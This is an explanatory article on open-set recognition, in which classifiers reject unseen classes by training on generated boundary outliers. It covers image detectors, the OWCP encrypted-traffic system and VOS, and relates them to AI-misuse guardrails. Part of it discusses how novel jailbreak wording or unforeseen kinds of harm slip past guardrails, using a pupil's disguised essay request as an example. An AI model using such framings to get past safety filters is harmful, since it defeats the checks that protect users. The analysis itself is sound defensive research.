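# Generated boundary outliers for rejecting unseen kinds of AI misuse, and whether attackers can evade them

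## How a classifier can answer "none of these"

Open-set recognition is a branch of machine learning in which a classifier must sort inputs into the classes it was trained to recognise (known classes) and reject inputs from classes for which it had no training examples (unknown classes). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual test, which is to train a classifier on K of a dataset's N classes and test it on all N. Open-set recognition matters for AI misuse because many of the filters that screen requests to chatbots learn from a fixed list of harms, and people keep finding harms that the list omits.

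One remedy is to generate artificial samples just outside the known classes and train the classifier to put them in an extra class meaning "none of these". Researchers have developed this method mostly on images and on encrypted network traffic, where the unknowns are new applications. They have recently tried it on harmful text, using samples written by language models. There appears to be no published account of a deployed misuse filter trained this way, so much of what we can conclude about AI requests is inferred from results on images and network traffic.

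### Why softmax always picks a class

A neural classifier with K known classes ends in K numbers called logits, one for each class, and a higher logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1, so all of the probability goes to the K known classes.

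Suppose a classifier that labels photographs as dog, cat or horse is given a photograph of a fox. The fox's fur and pointed ears resemble a dog's, so the logits might be 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for horse. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 156.8. Softmax divides each exponential by that sum, giving about 95% for dog, 5% for cat and less than 1% for horse, so the classifier labels the fox a dog with high confidence.

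A clear picture of a real dog might get logits of 9, 6 and 4 from the same classifier. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same as before, so the dog also gets 94.7%. The real dog's logits are much larger overall, which might have helped distinguish the two pictures, but softmax discards this difference.

This happens with real networks too. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. Confidence doesn't reliably fall as inputs get stranger, either. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always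 give high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental than softmax. Training a network on cats and dogs rewards it only for finding features that separate the two. If an aeroplane shares one of those features, the network will confidently label it a cat or a dog, even though it looks like neither.

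### A threshold on a score

The simpler remedy is to leave the trained classifier unchanged, score how familiar each input looks, and reject every input that scores below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of setting the threshold on known data only, so that 95% of known inputs pass. The unknown acceptance rate is the share of unknown inputs that also pass, and lower is better.

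Four scores recur in this field. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the K probabilities, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that this number is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, as the fox example shows. It can still be useful for ranking inputs, since unknowns get somewhat lower values on average.

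Energy keeps the information that softmax throws away. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

and a lower energy means a more familiar input. The fox above has an energy of −5.05 and the dog −9.05, though their softmax probabilities are identical. In the real pair from Liu and colleagues, the energies were −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture.

The other two scores ignore the logits and use the layer before them, where the network represents each input as a vector of, typically, several hundred numbers. The space of these vectors is the feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the Mahalanobis distance from an input's vector f to the nearest class average μ:

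M(x) = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance, a matrix recording how much the training vectors spread around their class averages in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where class members vary less. The published score has a minus sign in front, so that higher means more familiar. The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption, found that it failed, and used the distance to the nearest neighbours instead. They scaled every vector to length 1 and measured how far the input lies from its k-th closest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

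To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random unknown as stranger than a random known input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Sun and colleagues ran all four scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, with five other image collections as unknowns:

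| Score | What it uses | Average unknown acceptance rate | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Largest class probability | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| Energy | Overall size of the logits | 38.0% | 93.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Scaled distance to nearest class average | 37.9% | 86.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the k-th closest training example | 29.2% | 94.6% |

A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many unknowns, and the one with 90.9% accepted more than half of them. AUROC and the unknown acceptance rate can also rank detectors in opposite orders. When Liu and colleagues used pictures of textures as the unknowns, energy had a lower unknown acceptance rate than softmax (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). Averages also hide large differences between kinds of unknowns. In the nearest-neighbour comparison, Mahalanobis distance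 accepted 9% of the house numbers and 84% of the photographs of places.

No score can detect a difference that the features do not capture. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so cats and dogs overlapped in feature space. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from chance. Dogs are near unknowns in this test because they come from the same domain as the known classes. Near unknowns are generally harder to detect than far unknowns, which come from a different domain.

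### A class for everything else

The second remedy changes the classifier itself by adding a rejection class, an output numbered K+1 that means "none of the K known classes". If the classifier gave the fox a logit of 7 for this fourth class, softmax would assign the class 87% of the probability and leave dog with 12%. Training examples for the rejection class are hard to find because, by definition, it covers inputs that nobody thought of.

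*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed outlier exposure, which means training on an auxiliary set of inputs from outside the known classes. The set can contain almost any such inputs if it is large and varied, and what the network learns from them should carry over to other outsiders. The main version trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the K known classes when it receives an outlier, rather than adding a rejection class. This lowers the maximum softmax probability for outliers. With pictures scraped from the web as outliers, the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose from 89.3% to 97.8%.

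They also tried a rejection class and found it less competitive. In a more carefully controlled comparison, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) later found that the rejection class, the even-spread version and an energy-based version performed similarly when all three were trained in exactly the same way. This suggests that the choice of outliers matters more than what the network is trained to do with them.

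The mathematics in the same paper shows why the choice matters so much. Write p(x|in) for how common an input x is among the known data, p(x|out) for how common it is among the training outliers, and p(in) and p(out) for the overall shares of the two. An ideally trained rejection class then outputs

p(out|x) = p(x|out) p(out) / [p(x|in) p(in) + p(x|out) p(out)]

This is the best possible score if the unknowns that arrive later resemble the training outliers. In a region with neither known data nor outliers, the fraction is zero over zero. The network still outputs a score there, but training doesn't determine its value. How well the score works therefore depends on coverage, which is how closely the training outliers resemble the unknowns that arrive later.

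Li and colleagues showed this dependence in a deliberately small experiment. Their known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and their rejection class contained cups and skyscrapers. The trained network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that a rejection class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the later unknowns, and that this is often unrealistic. But two outlier classes are very few, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that variety helps. Their detector did clearly better with 30 outlier classes than with ten, though more than 30 added little. They also report improvements on unknowns quite unlike the training outliers. For example, a detector for house numbers got better at flagging emojis after training with only natural images as outliers.

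At that time, collected outliers also worked better than generated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them with outliers from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce samples and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Classifiers trained with the generated samples reached an AUROC of 89.6% on CIFAR-10, only slightly above the 88.1% for plain softmax. Further training on collected pictures raised the AUROC to 97.2%. The generators of 2018 could not reliably produce text.

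Later work has turned to generated outliers for two main reasons. First, real unknowns are so diverse and unpredictable that nobody can practically collect a representative set. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* and have a language model write substitutes. Second, a random photograph lies far from most known classes and is easy to reject, so the network learns little from it about the difficult cases. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images were not very informative for spotting flaws in manufactured goods, where the anomaly may be very subtle. A generator can produce boundary outliers, which are samples right at the edge of a known class that a web crawl would seldom find. If they surround a class closely enough, the classifier should learn a tight border around it and reject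 what lies outside.

That expectation may not hold. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers in training, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of crude ones, such as noise, got slightly worse. A tight border also doesn't help reject an unknown that falls inside it, as the dogs fell among the cats. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent work on open-set recognition has moved away from generated samples, partly out of concern that they may misrepresent real unknowns.

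### Guardrails and two kinds of novelty

A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens the requests to an AI system, its answers, or both. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is typical. It labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial, then selects the harm categories that apply from a fixed list (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A harm category is one kind of misuse, such as facilitating gambling.

A request can be new to a guardrail in form or in content, and the two call for different defences. Suppose a school's homework assistant has a guardrail trained to stop it writing pupils' essays for them. A pupil who asks for the essay as a dialogue between two pirates is using novelty of form, a familiar aim in an unfamiliar wording or format. Most new jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, are of this kind. A pupil who asks in plain words for a fake note from a parent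 is using novelty of content, because the guardrail was never trained on fake notes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for images, contrasting a dog in a raincoat, which is still a dog, with a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

In practice, it can be hard to separate new wording of a known harm from a new kind of harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a production guardrail at the security company Sangfor, distinguishes known harms in new wording from scenarios that its examples had not covered. But each of those scenarios still falls under one of ten fixed harm categories, so it is new only at a finer level of detail. In any case, success against reworded known harms is no evidence of success against new kinds of harm.

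Suppose the request for a fake note arrives at a guardrail that has a safe class, several harm categories and a rejection class. Three things can happen:

| Output for the unseen harm | Does the request get through? | What the school learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected as unknown | No, if the school blocks or holds unknowns | Something new has appeared |
| Blocked under a wrong category, such as essay writing | No | A misleading label |
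| Passed as safe | Yes | Nothing |

Only the last outcome lets the request through, so a classifier can fail to recognise a new kind of misuse and still block it. The outcome in the middle row is common enough to matter. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail trained with four randomly chosen risk topics left out. On three of them, it did about as well as a version trained on everything. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. The guardrail only had to decide whether a request was safe or unsafe, and it evidently learned enough about unsafe requests in general from the remaining topics to handle most of the omitted ones. Copyright violations presumably have less in common with the other harms.

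An unknown acceptance rate counts a fake note blocked as essay writing and a fake note passed as safe as the same mistake, since in both cases the classifier took an unknown for something known. This is fair for a school that wants to discover new kinds of misuse, but the rate can exaggerate the danger for a school that only wants to stop them.

### One name for two error rates

Guardrail studies often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged requests that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flagged. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A guardrail with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64, below the ordinary average of 70, because the harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower value. Scores vary widely even for harms that platforms' written policies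 name. In tests on Instagram's policies, *Poly-Guard* (2025) found an average F1 across guardrails of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation.

A worse source of confusion is the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" (FPR95), because papers disagree about which inputs count as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant counted known inputs as positive in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Abbas and colleagues do the same, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In all three, FPR95 is the unknown acceptance rate, the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones. Hendrycks and colleagues counted unknown inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Similarly,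 *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) counts harmful prompts as positive, so its FPR95 is a false alarm rate, the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. One survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of unknowns accepted but then connects it with a model's "propensity for false alarms".

The difference is large in practice. Suppose a service receives a million acceptable requests a day, all of known kinds. With a false alarm rate of 2%, it wrongly flags 20,000 of them and misses 5% of harmful requests. With an unknown acceptance rate of 2%, it lets through 2% of the unknowns and flags 50,000 acceptable requests, because the threshold is set to reject 5% of known inputs. At that threshold, it would flag those 50,000 even if it let through no unknowns. Comparing FPR95 between studies is therefore meaningless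 without checking which inputs each study counted as positive.

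## Unknown applications in encrypted traffic

When a phone app exchanges data with a server, encryption hides the content of the messages but not the number, size or direction of the packets. These often differ enough between apps for a classifier to tell which app produced the traffic. Network operators use such classifiers to manage their networks and to find malware. No list of apps is complete, so the classifiers need a way to reject traffic from apps they weren't trained on. But according to *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026), most studies of darknet traffic still assume that every service in the test also appeared in training.

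Some researchers train a rejection class on traffic from other sources, which they call the "background". This approach has the coverage problem described in the previous section. Dahanayaka, Ginige and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust open-set classification for encrypted traffic fingerprinting* that an unknown source may look more like a known class than like the background. In their tests, the method worked well on one set of website visits and poorly on a set of YouTube videos.

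In *Facing Unknown*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) generate training examples for the missing "unknown" class. Their system, OWCP (open-world contrastive pre-training), finds training traffic at the edge of each known app's class, trains a generator to imitate it, and trains a classifier to label the imitations "unknown". It is a fairly pure example of training on boundary outliers.

### From packets to feature vectors

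OWCP classifies flows, each consisting of the packets that pass in both directions over one connection. From each flow it takes 64 bytes of encrypted content from each of six packets, and the lengths of 128 packets. Each length has a plus sign if the packet is going to the server and a minus sign if it is coming back, so the lengths might begin +328, −1074, −180, +328. OWCP discards the network addresses and port numbers, which a classifier could memorise without learning anything about how the app behaves.

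It then cuts the bytes into pairs and treats each pair and each packet length as a word. Each flow becomes a "sentence" of 322 words, including a start marker and a separator. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns this sentence into a feature vector.

Contrastive pre-training shapes the feature space. For each training flow x, OWCP picks one flow from the same app (y⁺) and one from a different app (y⁻). It then adjusts the network so that x moves closer to y⁺ and further from y⁻. The usual loss function for this is

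L = −log { exp[sim(x, y⁺)/τ] / ( exp[sim(x, y⁺)/τ] + Σ exp[sim(x, y⁻)/τ] ) }

Here sim is the similarity of two feature vectors, the sum runs over flows from other apps, and a lower temperature τ makes the loss depend more on the most similar of those flows. The paper prints a different formula, which would also pull x towards the chosen flow from another app. This is presumably a misprint.

This training rewards the network only for separating the known apps from one another. It is partly luck whether the same features also separate an unknown app from the known ones, as it was with the dogs that landed among the cats in the previous section.

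### Finding the edge of an app

OWCP draws a sphere around each known app in feature space. The centre c_k is the average feature vector of app k's training flows, and the radius Δ_k must be large enough to contain all of them:

‖θ(x) − c_k‖ ≤ Δ_k for every training flow x of app k

where θ(x) is the feature vector of x. The smallest radius that satisfies this is the distance to the farthest training flow. A flow counts as marginal if it lies within a small distance ε of the surface. If the farthest flow is 5.0 from the centre and ε is 0.2, then a flow at 4.9 is marginal and a flow at 4.6 is not.

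A sphere only roughly approximates the boundary of an app's flows. If the flows form a long, thin cloud, only those at its two ends lie near the sphere's surface, so those along its sides never count as marginal, even though they are also at the edge of the cloud. A single unusual flow could also set the radius for the whole app.

Some marginal flows have little to do with the app that produced them. Developers use third-party libraries for logins, advertising and analytics, and each library produces much the same traffic in every app that includes it. For example, the shopping app Taobao sends some of its traffic to amap.com and alicdn.com, and the video app Youku may contact the same domains. *Robust Smartphone App Identification Via Encrypted Network Traffic Analysis* (2017) described such "ambiguous traffic" as a weakness of its authors' previous system. If a known and an unknown app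 produce identical library flows, no classifier can accept those flows from the known app and reject them from the unknown one.

OWCP therefore drops a marginal flow if its destination address and port, its server name, or its security certificate also appears in another app's traffic. This filter can only compare known apps, so it would not drop traffic from a library that one known app shares with many unknown ones. A guardrail might have similar trouble with stock phrases and prompt templates that appear in both harmless and harmful requests.

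### The generator, the unknown class and the threshold

The remaining marginal flows are the training data for a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator G turns random noise z into artificial flows, and its discriminator D estimates the probability that a flow is real. The two train against each other on the standard objective:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

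where x is a real marginal flow. The discriminator tries to make the expression large by telling real flows from artificial ones, and the generator tries to make it small by fooling the discriminator.

The final classifier starts from the pre-trained transformer and learns a rejection class, "unknown", from the generated flows. OWCP assigns a new flow to the most probable known app if that app's probability is at least 0.7. Otherwise it labels the flow unknown.

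Because the probabilities add up to 1, no known app can reach 0.7 once the unknown class has more than 0.3. A flow that gets 0.65 for Taobao and 0.35 for unknown is therefore rejected, even though Taobao scores higher. A flow that gets 0.6 for Taobao, 0.4 for Youku and 0 for unknown is also rejected. The threshold alone can reject flows, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself prove that the generated flows were useful.

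### Results

The main test used CrossPlatform, a collection of traffic from 215 Android apps popular in China, India and the United States. Li, Feng and colleagues chose 172 apps at random as known classes and kept the other 43 as unknowns. They trained on 19,117 flows, about 111 per known app, and tested on 2,389 known and 3,954 unknown flows. They also used two smaller datasets, ISCX17 (14 known and three unknown classes) and USTC-TFC (16 known and four unknown). Half the classes in USTC-TFC are malicious traffic.

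The most informative baselines use the same pre-trained transformer without generated flows. One puts a threshold on the softmax probability. The other, OpenMax, measures how far an input lies from the average of its predicted class and moves probability to "unknown" if the distance is unusually large. FlowPrint, also a baseline, is an older method for identifying apps.

| Method | CrossPlatform F1 | CrossPlatform accuracy | ISCX17 F1 | ISCX17 accuracy | USTC-TFC F1 | USTC-TFC accuracy |
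|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWCP | 94.62 | 93.01 | 77.85 | 80.51 | 90.96 | 88.69 |
| OpenMax, same transformer | 92.26 | 90.15 | 73.75 | 75.51 | 89.01 | 83.07 |
| Softmax threshold, same transformer | 92.44 | 87.77 | 73.19 | 72.33 | 87.18 | 76.68 |
| FlowPrint | 80.04 | 79.65 | 62.36 | 68.79 | 69.01 | 58.29 |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of known flows handled correctly and the share of unknown flows rejected. OWCP's advantage is larger in accuracy than in F1. On CrossPlatform, OWCP beats the softmax threshold by 2.2 points of F1 and 5.2 points of accuracy. On USTC-TFC, the gaps are 3.8 and 12.0 points. This is probably because F1 is averaged over classes, so "unknown" is only one of 173 classes on CrossPlatform, while rejecting unknowns makes up half of the accuracy score. Accuracy is therefore the more useful measure for readers who mainly care about catching unknowns.

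The accuracy figures also limit how many unknown flows each method can have accepted. OWCP's accuracy of 93.01% on CrossPlatform means that it accepted at most 14% of unknown flows, which is the share it would have accepted if it had handled every known flow correctly. The maximum for the softmax threshold on CrossPlatform is 24%, and the maximum for OWCP on ISCX17 is 39%.

Li, Feng and colleagues stress how little OWCP's performance drops when unknown apps appear. On CrossPlatform, its F1 was 96.21 with known apps only and 1.6 points lower with unknown apps included. The drop was larger on USTC-TFC, the third dataset and the one with malicious traffic, where F1 fell from 99.56 to 90.96.

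### How much do the generated flows contribute?

To find out which parts of OWCP matter, its developers removed them one at a time on CrossPlatform:

| Part removed | Open-world F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.62 | |
| Filter for shared libraries | 93.81 | −0.81 |
| Packet lengths | 93.37 | −1.25 |
| Encrypted bytes | 91.87 | −2.75 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 91.59 | −3.03 |

None of these versions removes only the generated flows, which would be the most direct test of their effect. The closest substitute is the softmax threshold on the same transformer, which scored 92.44. It lacks both the generated flows and the unknown output, so the 2.2-point gap is a rough estimate of their combined contribution. The gap may also reflect differences in how carefully the thresholds were tuned.

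Pre-training seems to matter at least as much. Without it, OWCP scored 91.59 even with its generated flows, worse than the pre-trained transformer with a plain threshold. This makes sense because OWCP uses the feature space to identify marginal flows, and a poor feature space leads it to pick the wrong ones. Similarly, Dahanayaka and colleagues found across five traffic datasets that better regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training data, improved the results of every open-set method they tried.

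The choice of threshold is a more serious worry. Li, Feng and colleagues say it can be set by trying different values on training flows "plus a sampling of open-world flows", and they settled on 0.7. But an operator has no sample of the apps that will appear next month. If the sample came from the same 43 apps as the test, the threshold was partly fitted to the unknown apps it was supposed to catch. The equivalent for a guardrail would be tuning it on examples of the unforeseen misuse it is meant to reject.

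Using one threshold for 172 apps is also questionable, since some apps are harder to recognise than others. *UDFS* (2025) criticises fixed global rules for ignoring such differences. OWCP's developers split the known flows at random into training and test sets, which can inflate results if closely related flows end up in both. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) argues that the choice of split is decisive.

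Performance also depends on the share of unknown classes. When Li, Feng and colleagues raised the share of unknown apps from 10% to 50%, open-world F1 fell, and they call the effect "non-negligible" above 30%. F1 on known apps alone rose, presumably because there were fewer of them to tell apart. They advise keeping the share of unknown classes within a reasonable range, but operators can't choose it. They also note that Google Play offers over 2.6 million apps, and 172 apps are less than 0.01% of that. Most traffic comes from popular apps, so the share of unknown flows would be much lower than those figures suggest, but a test with 20% of classes unknown is still an easy one.

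A standard measure called openness makes it possible to compare this with other experiments:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (classes to recognise + test classes)]

With 172 known apps and 215 in the test, openness is 5.7%. It is about 9% when 30% of the apps are unknown and about 18% when half are. *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (Jang, 2021) tested a different system at openness from 4.7% to 45.4%, with handwritten digits as known classes and letters as unknowns. It also tested a version trained in the same way but without generated samples, a control that OWCP lacks. The generated samples clearly helped at high openness but made no significant difference at low openness.

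If traffic behaves like handwriting, OWCP's main test falls in the range where generated outliers make the least difference, and a harder test might show a larger benefit. The harder tests on CrossPlatform can't settle this, because the results include only OWCP's decline, not that of its rivals.

### A generator rewarded for imitation

OWCP is meant to generate flows that resemble known apps but belong to none of them. Its GAN objective rewards the resemblance but seems to have no term that pushes the generated flows outside the known classes.

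OWCP trains its GAN on real flows from known apps, which is a problem in theory. A perfectly trained GAN produces samples with exactly the same distribution as its training data, and its discriminator can only guess which samples are real. A perfect generator in OWCP would therefore produce ordinary known-app traffic, and the classifier would learn to label that traffic unknown.

The formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues in the previous section shows how bad this could get. If the classifier trains on m real marginal flows and g generated flows with the same distribution, an ideal classifier would give any such flow a probability of g/(m + g) of being unknown. With equal numbers, that probability is 50%, so no known app could reach the threshold of 0.7, and OWCP would reject genuine flows at the edge of every known app. To avoid this, g would have to stay below about 43% of m.

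The classifier would in effect shrink the region it accepts for each known app. The harm is limited because marginal flows are a small minority, and a network that has learned to reject a shell around an app may also reject whatever lies beyond it, though nothing in the training data guarantees this. There is also a hint that the problem is real, because F1 on known apps alone fell by 1.15 points when Li, Feng and colleagues left the shared-library flows in. They attribute the drop to the classifier mistaking known flows for simulated unknowns.

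Real GANs produce some samples that fall outside the distribution they were trained to match, and OWCP may work because of those samples. If so, improving the generator could make the detector worse.

Earlier work did include a push. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a term to the generator's objective:

β × E[ KL( U ‖ P(y | G(z)) ) ]

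P(y | G(z)) is the classifier's probability for each known class for a generated sample, and U spreads the probability evenly over those classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are. The discriminator penalises samples that look unlike the known data, and the new term penalises samples that the classifier can confidently assign to a known class. The best compromise for the generator is to produce samples near the edge of the known data, and the weight β sets the balance between the two penalties.

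Lee and colleagues also compared boundary outliers with real photographs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of scenes. With no outliers in training, its unknown acceptance rate was 86.0%. Using house numbers as outliers raised the rate slightly to 89.5%, although the classifier became almost perfect at rejecting house numbers. Boundary outliers from the GAN lowered the rate to 60.9%, a real improvement that still left the classifier a poor detector.

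*CNS-Net* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same push term to recognise new families of malware, and its experiment comes closest to measuring what OWCP loses by leaving the term out. The model was trained on 80 families and tested with 20 more. Detection accuracy, again the average of the known and unknown shares, was 71.4% with no generated samples. It rose to 82.7% with a plain GAN and a penalty for assigning its samples to known families, and to 86.2% with the push term added. Plain imitation therefore produced most of the gain, contrary to what the theory suggests, and the push term added 3.5 points. That figure may overstate the term's effect on the generator, because the term also trains the classifier.

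Pushing generated outliers outwards doesn't ensure that they surround the data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, tested Lee and colleagues' method on a toy problem with two classes on the surface of a sphere. Even after much tuning, the generated samples covered only part of the border. The objective doesn't reward variety, so a generator can do well by producing samples along only one stretch of the border. Lee and colleagues had achieved full coverage in their own toy experiment, but they used a classifier already trained on outliers from around the border.

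Vernekar and colleagues replaced the GAN with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. They made some outliers by nudging real images in directions in which the data hardly vary, and others by sampling at the edge of each class in the compressed space. They then trained a rejection class on both. The table compares unknown acceptance rates, where lower is better:

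| Known classes | Unknown classes | Autoencoder outliers | GAN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | Handwritten letters | 1.6% | 31.0% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Five types of clothing | Five other types | 19.7% | 55.8% |

Better outliers made a very large difference for letters and clothing but none for unseen digits. On the digits, an ordinary softmax threshold did better than either method, at 18.2%. A method that surrounds the known classes more thoroughly can still miss unknowns that are close to them, and it is hard to predict when it will.

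### Other ways to generate the unknowns

Training a rejection class on GAN samples goes back at least to Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*. Their generator takes a code for the class it should produce. If the code mixes several classes, the generator draws something in between, such as a character that is part 3 and part 8. They keep a sample only if an ordinary classifier does not assign it to the class with the largest share of the mixture. This removes many samples that are just known characters. OWCP does not make this check.

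The method assumes that unknown classes are roughly blends of known ones. That is plausible for handwriting, and perhaps for apps built from the same libraries, but the gains were modest. On a larger set of handwritten symbols, the poor quality of the generated samples limited the classifier's performance. In a later comparison by Jang on CIFAR-10, generative OpenMax had an AUROC of 67.5%, compared with 69.5% for OpenMax without generated samples.

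Jang's own system reached 79.1%. It has ten synthetic unknown classes instead of one, and its generator must produce realistic samples that the classifier assigns to the requested class. This discourages the generator from producing the same kind of sample repeatedly. The classifier also skips any sample that a second network, trained only on known classes, classifies with confidence. OWCP's objective encourages its generator to produce flows that are indistinguishable from a known app's traffic, and a check like this would discard them.

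*Open Set Recognition for Encrypted Traffic* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2022) combined boundary samples with a partition of each class into smaller parts. Partitioning is appealing for apps because a single app may produce logins, video and chat messages that form separate clusters in feature space. One sphere around all the clusters would also enclose the empty space between them, where an unknown app could go undetected.

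Huang (2023), in *Classification Modelling for Encrypted Network Traffic Captured in Air*, worked on identifying YouTube videos from encrypted Wi-Fi signals. Her model adds random noise when generating artificial outliers so that they represent a wider range of unknowns. She argues that nobody knows beforehand whether the unknowns will be near the known classes or far from them, and that most detectors handle only one of these cases well. Her model performed about as well as the specialised detectors in both cases.

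Image researchers have meanwhile returned to pushing generated samples into the empty regions between known classes, which OWCP does not do. *Open set recognition method with open generation and feature optimization* (Xiang, Huang and Dong, 2025) combines this with a more compact arrangement of the known classes. Together, the two changes raised AUROC by at least three points over an earlier method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. In traffic classification, *TAO-Net* (2025) detects unknown flows by how their features change between the layers of a transformer, without using a catch-all "other" class. It then has a language model suggest which application each rejected flow came from.

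## Outliers sampled in feature space

A GAN generates a whole flow or picture, which the classifier then reduces to a feature vector. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) draws artificial feature vectors directly. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed VOS for object detectors, which find and label each object in a photograph, and for ordinary image classifiers. Their motivating example is a driving system that encounters a moose and confidently labels it as one of its known classes.

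A feature vector contains far fewer numbers than a photograph, so a simple statistical formula can replace the generator network. But nobody can turn the vector back into a picture to inspect it, whereas a person can read an outlier that a language model has written as text.

### How VOS draws an outlier

VOS assumes, as the Mahalanobis score does, that each known class k forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space, a multivariate Gaussian:

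h(x) ~ N(μ_k, Σ) for x in class k

Here h(x) is the feature vector, μ_k is the average feature vector for class k, and all classes share the covariance Σ. Because the feature space changes during training, VOS re-estimates μ_k and Σ from a rolling queue of up to 1,000 recent examples per class.

The density of a vector v under class k is

p_k(v) = exp[−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)] / [(2π)^(m/2) |Σ|^(1/2)]

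where m is the number of features. VOS draws vectors from this Gaussian and keeps those with a density below a small threshold ε. In practice, Du and colleagues set the threshold by rank. They make 10,000 draws per class and keep only the least likely one. The Mahalanobis distance is the only part of the formula that varies between draws, so the least likely draw is simply the one farthest from the class average by that measure.

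OWCP imitates real flows at the edge of a class, while VOS samples from a Gaussian model of the whole class and keeps only the least likely samples as outliers. If the Gaussian is accurate, only about one real example in 10,000 lies as far out, so learning to reject that region means wrongly rejecting few real examples. An inaccurate Gaussian can place outliers among real examples. The formula also doesn't prevent an outlier generated for one class from landing inside another.

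### How VOS trains on its outliers

The last layer of the network computes the logits by multiplying the feature vector by a matrix of weights. It can do this for an artificial vector too, so VOS can calculate an energy E(v) for each outlier. A small extra network φ then turns energy into a probability that the input is known:

p(known | v) = 1 / [1 + exp(φ(E(v)))]

The training loss is

L = average over outliers of −log[1 − p(known | v)] + average over real objects of −log p(known | x)

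An outlier adds 2.3 to the loss if the network gives it a 90% probability of being known, but only 0.1 if that probability is 10%. VOS adds this loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary losses for finding and labelling objects. It starts doing so two-thirds of the way through training, because before then the classes are too poorly separated for the Gaussians to be useful.

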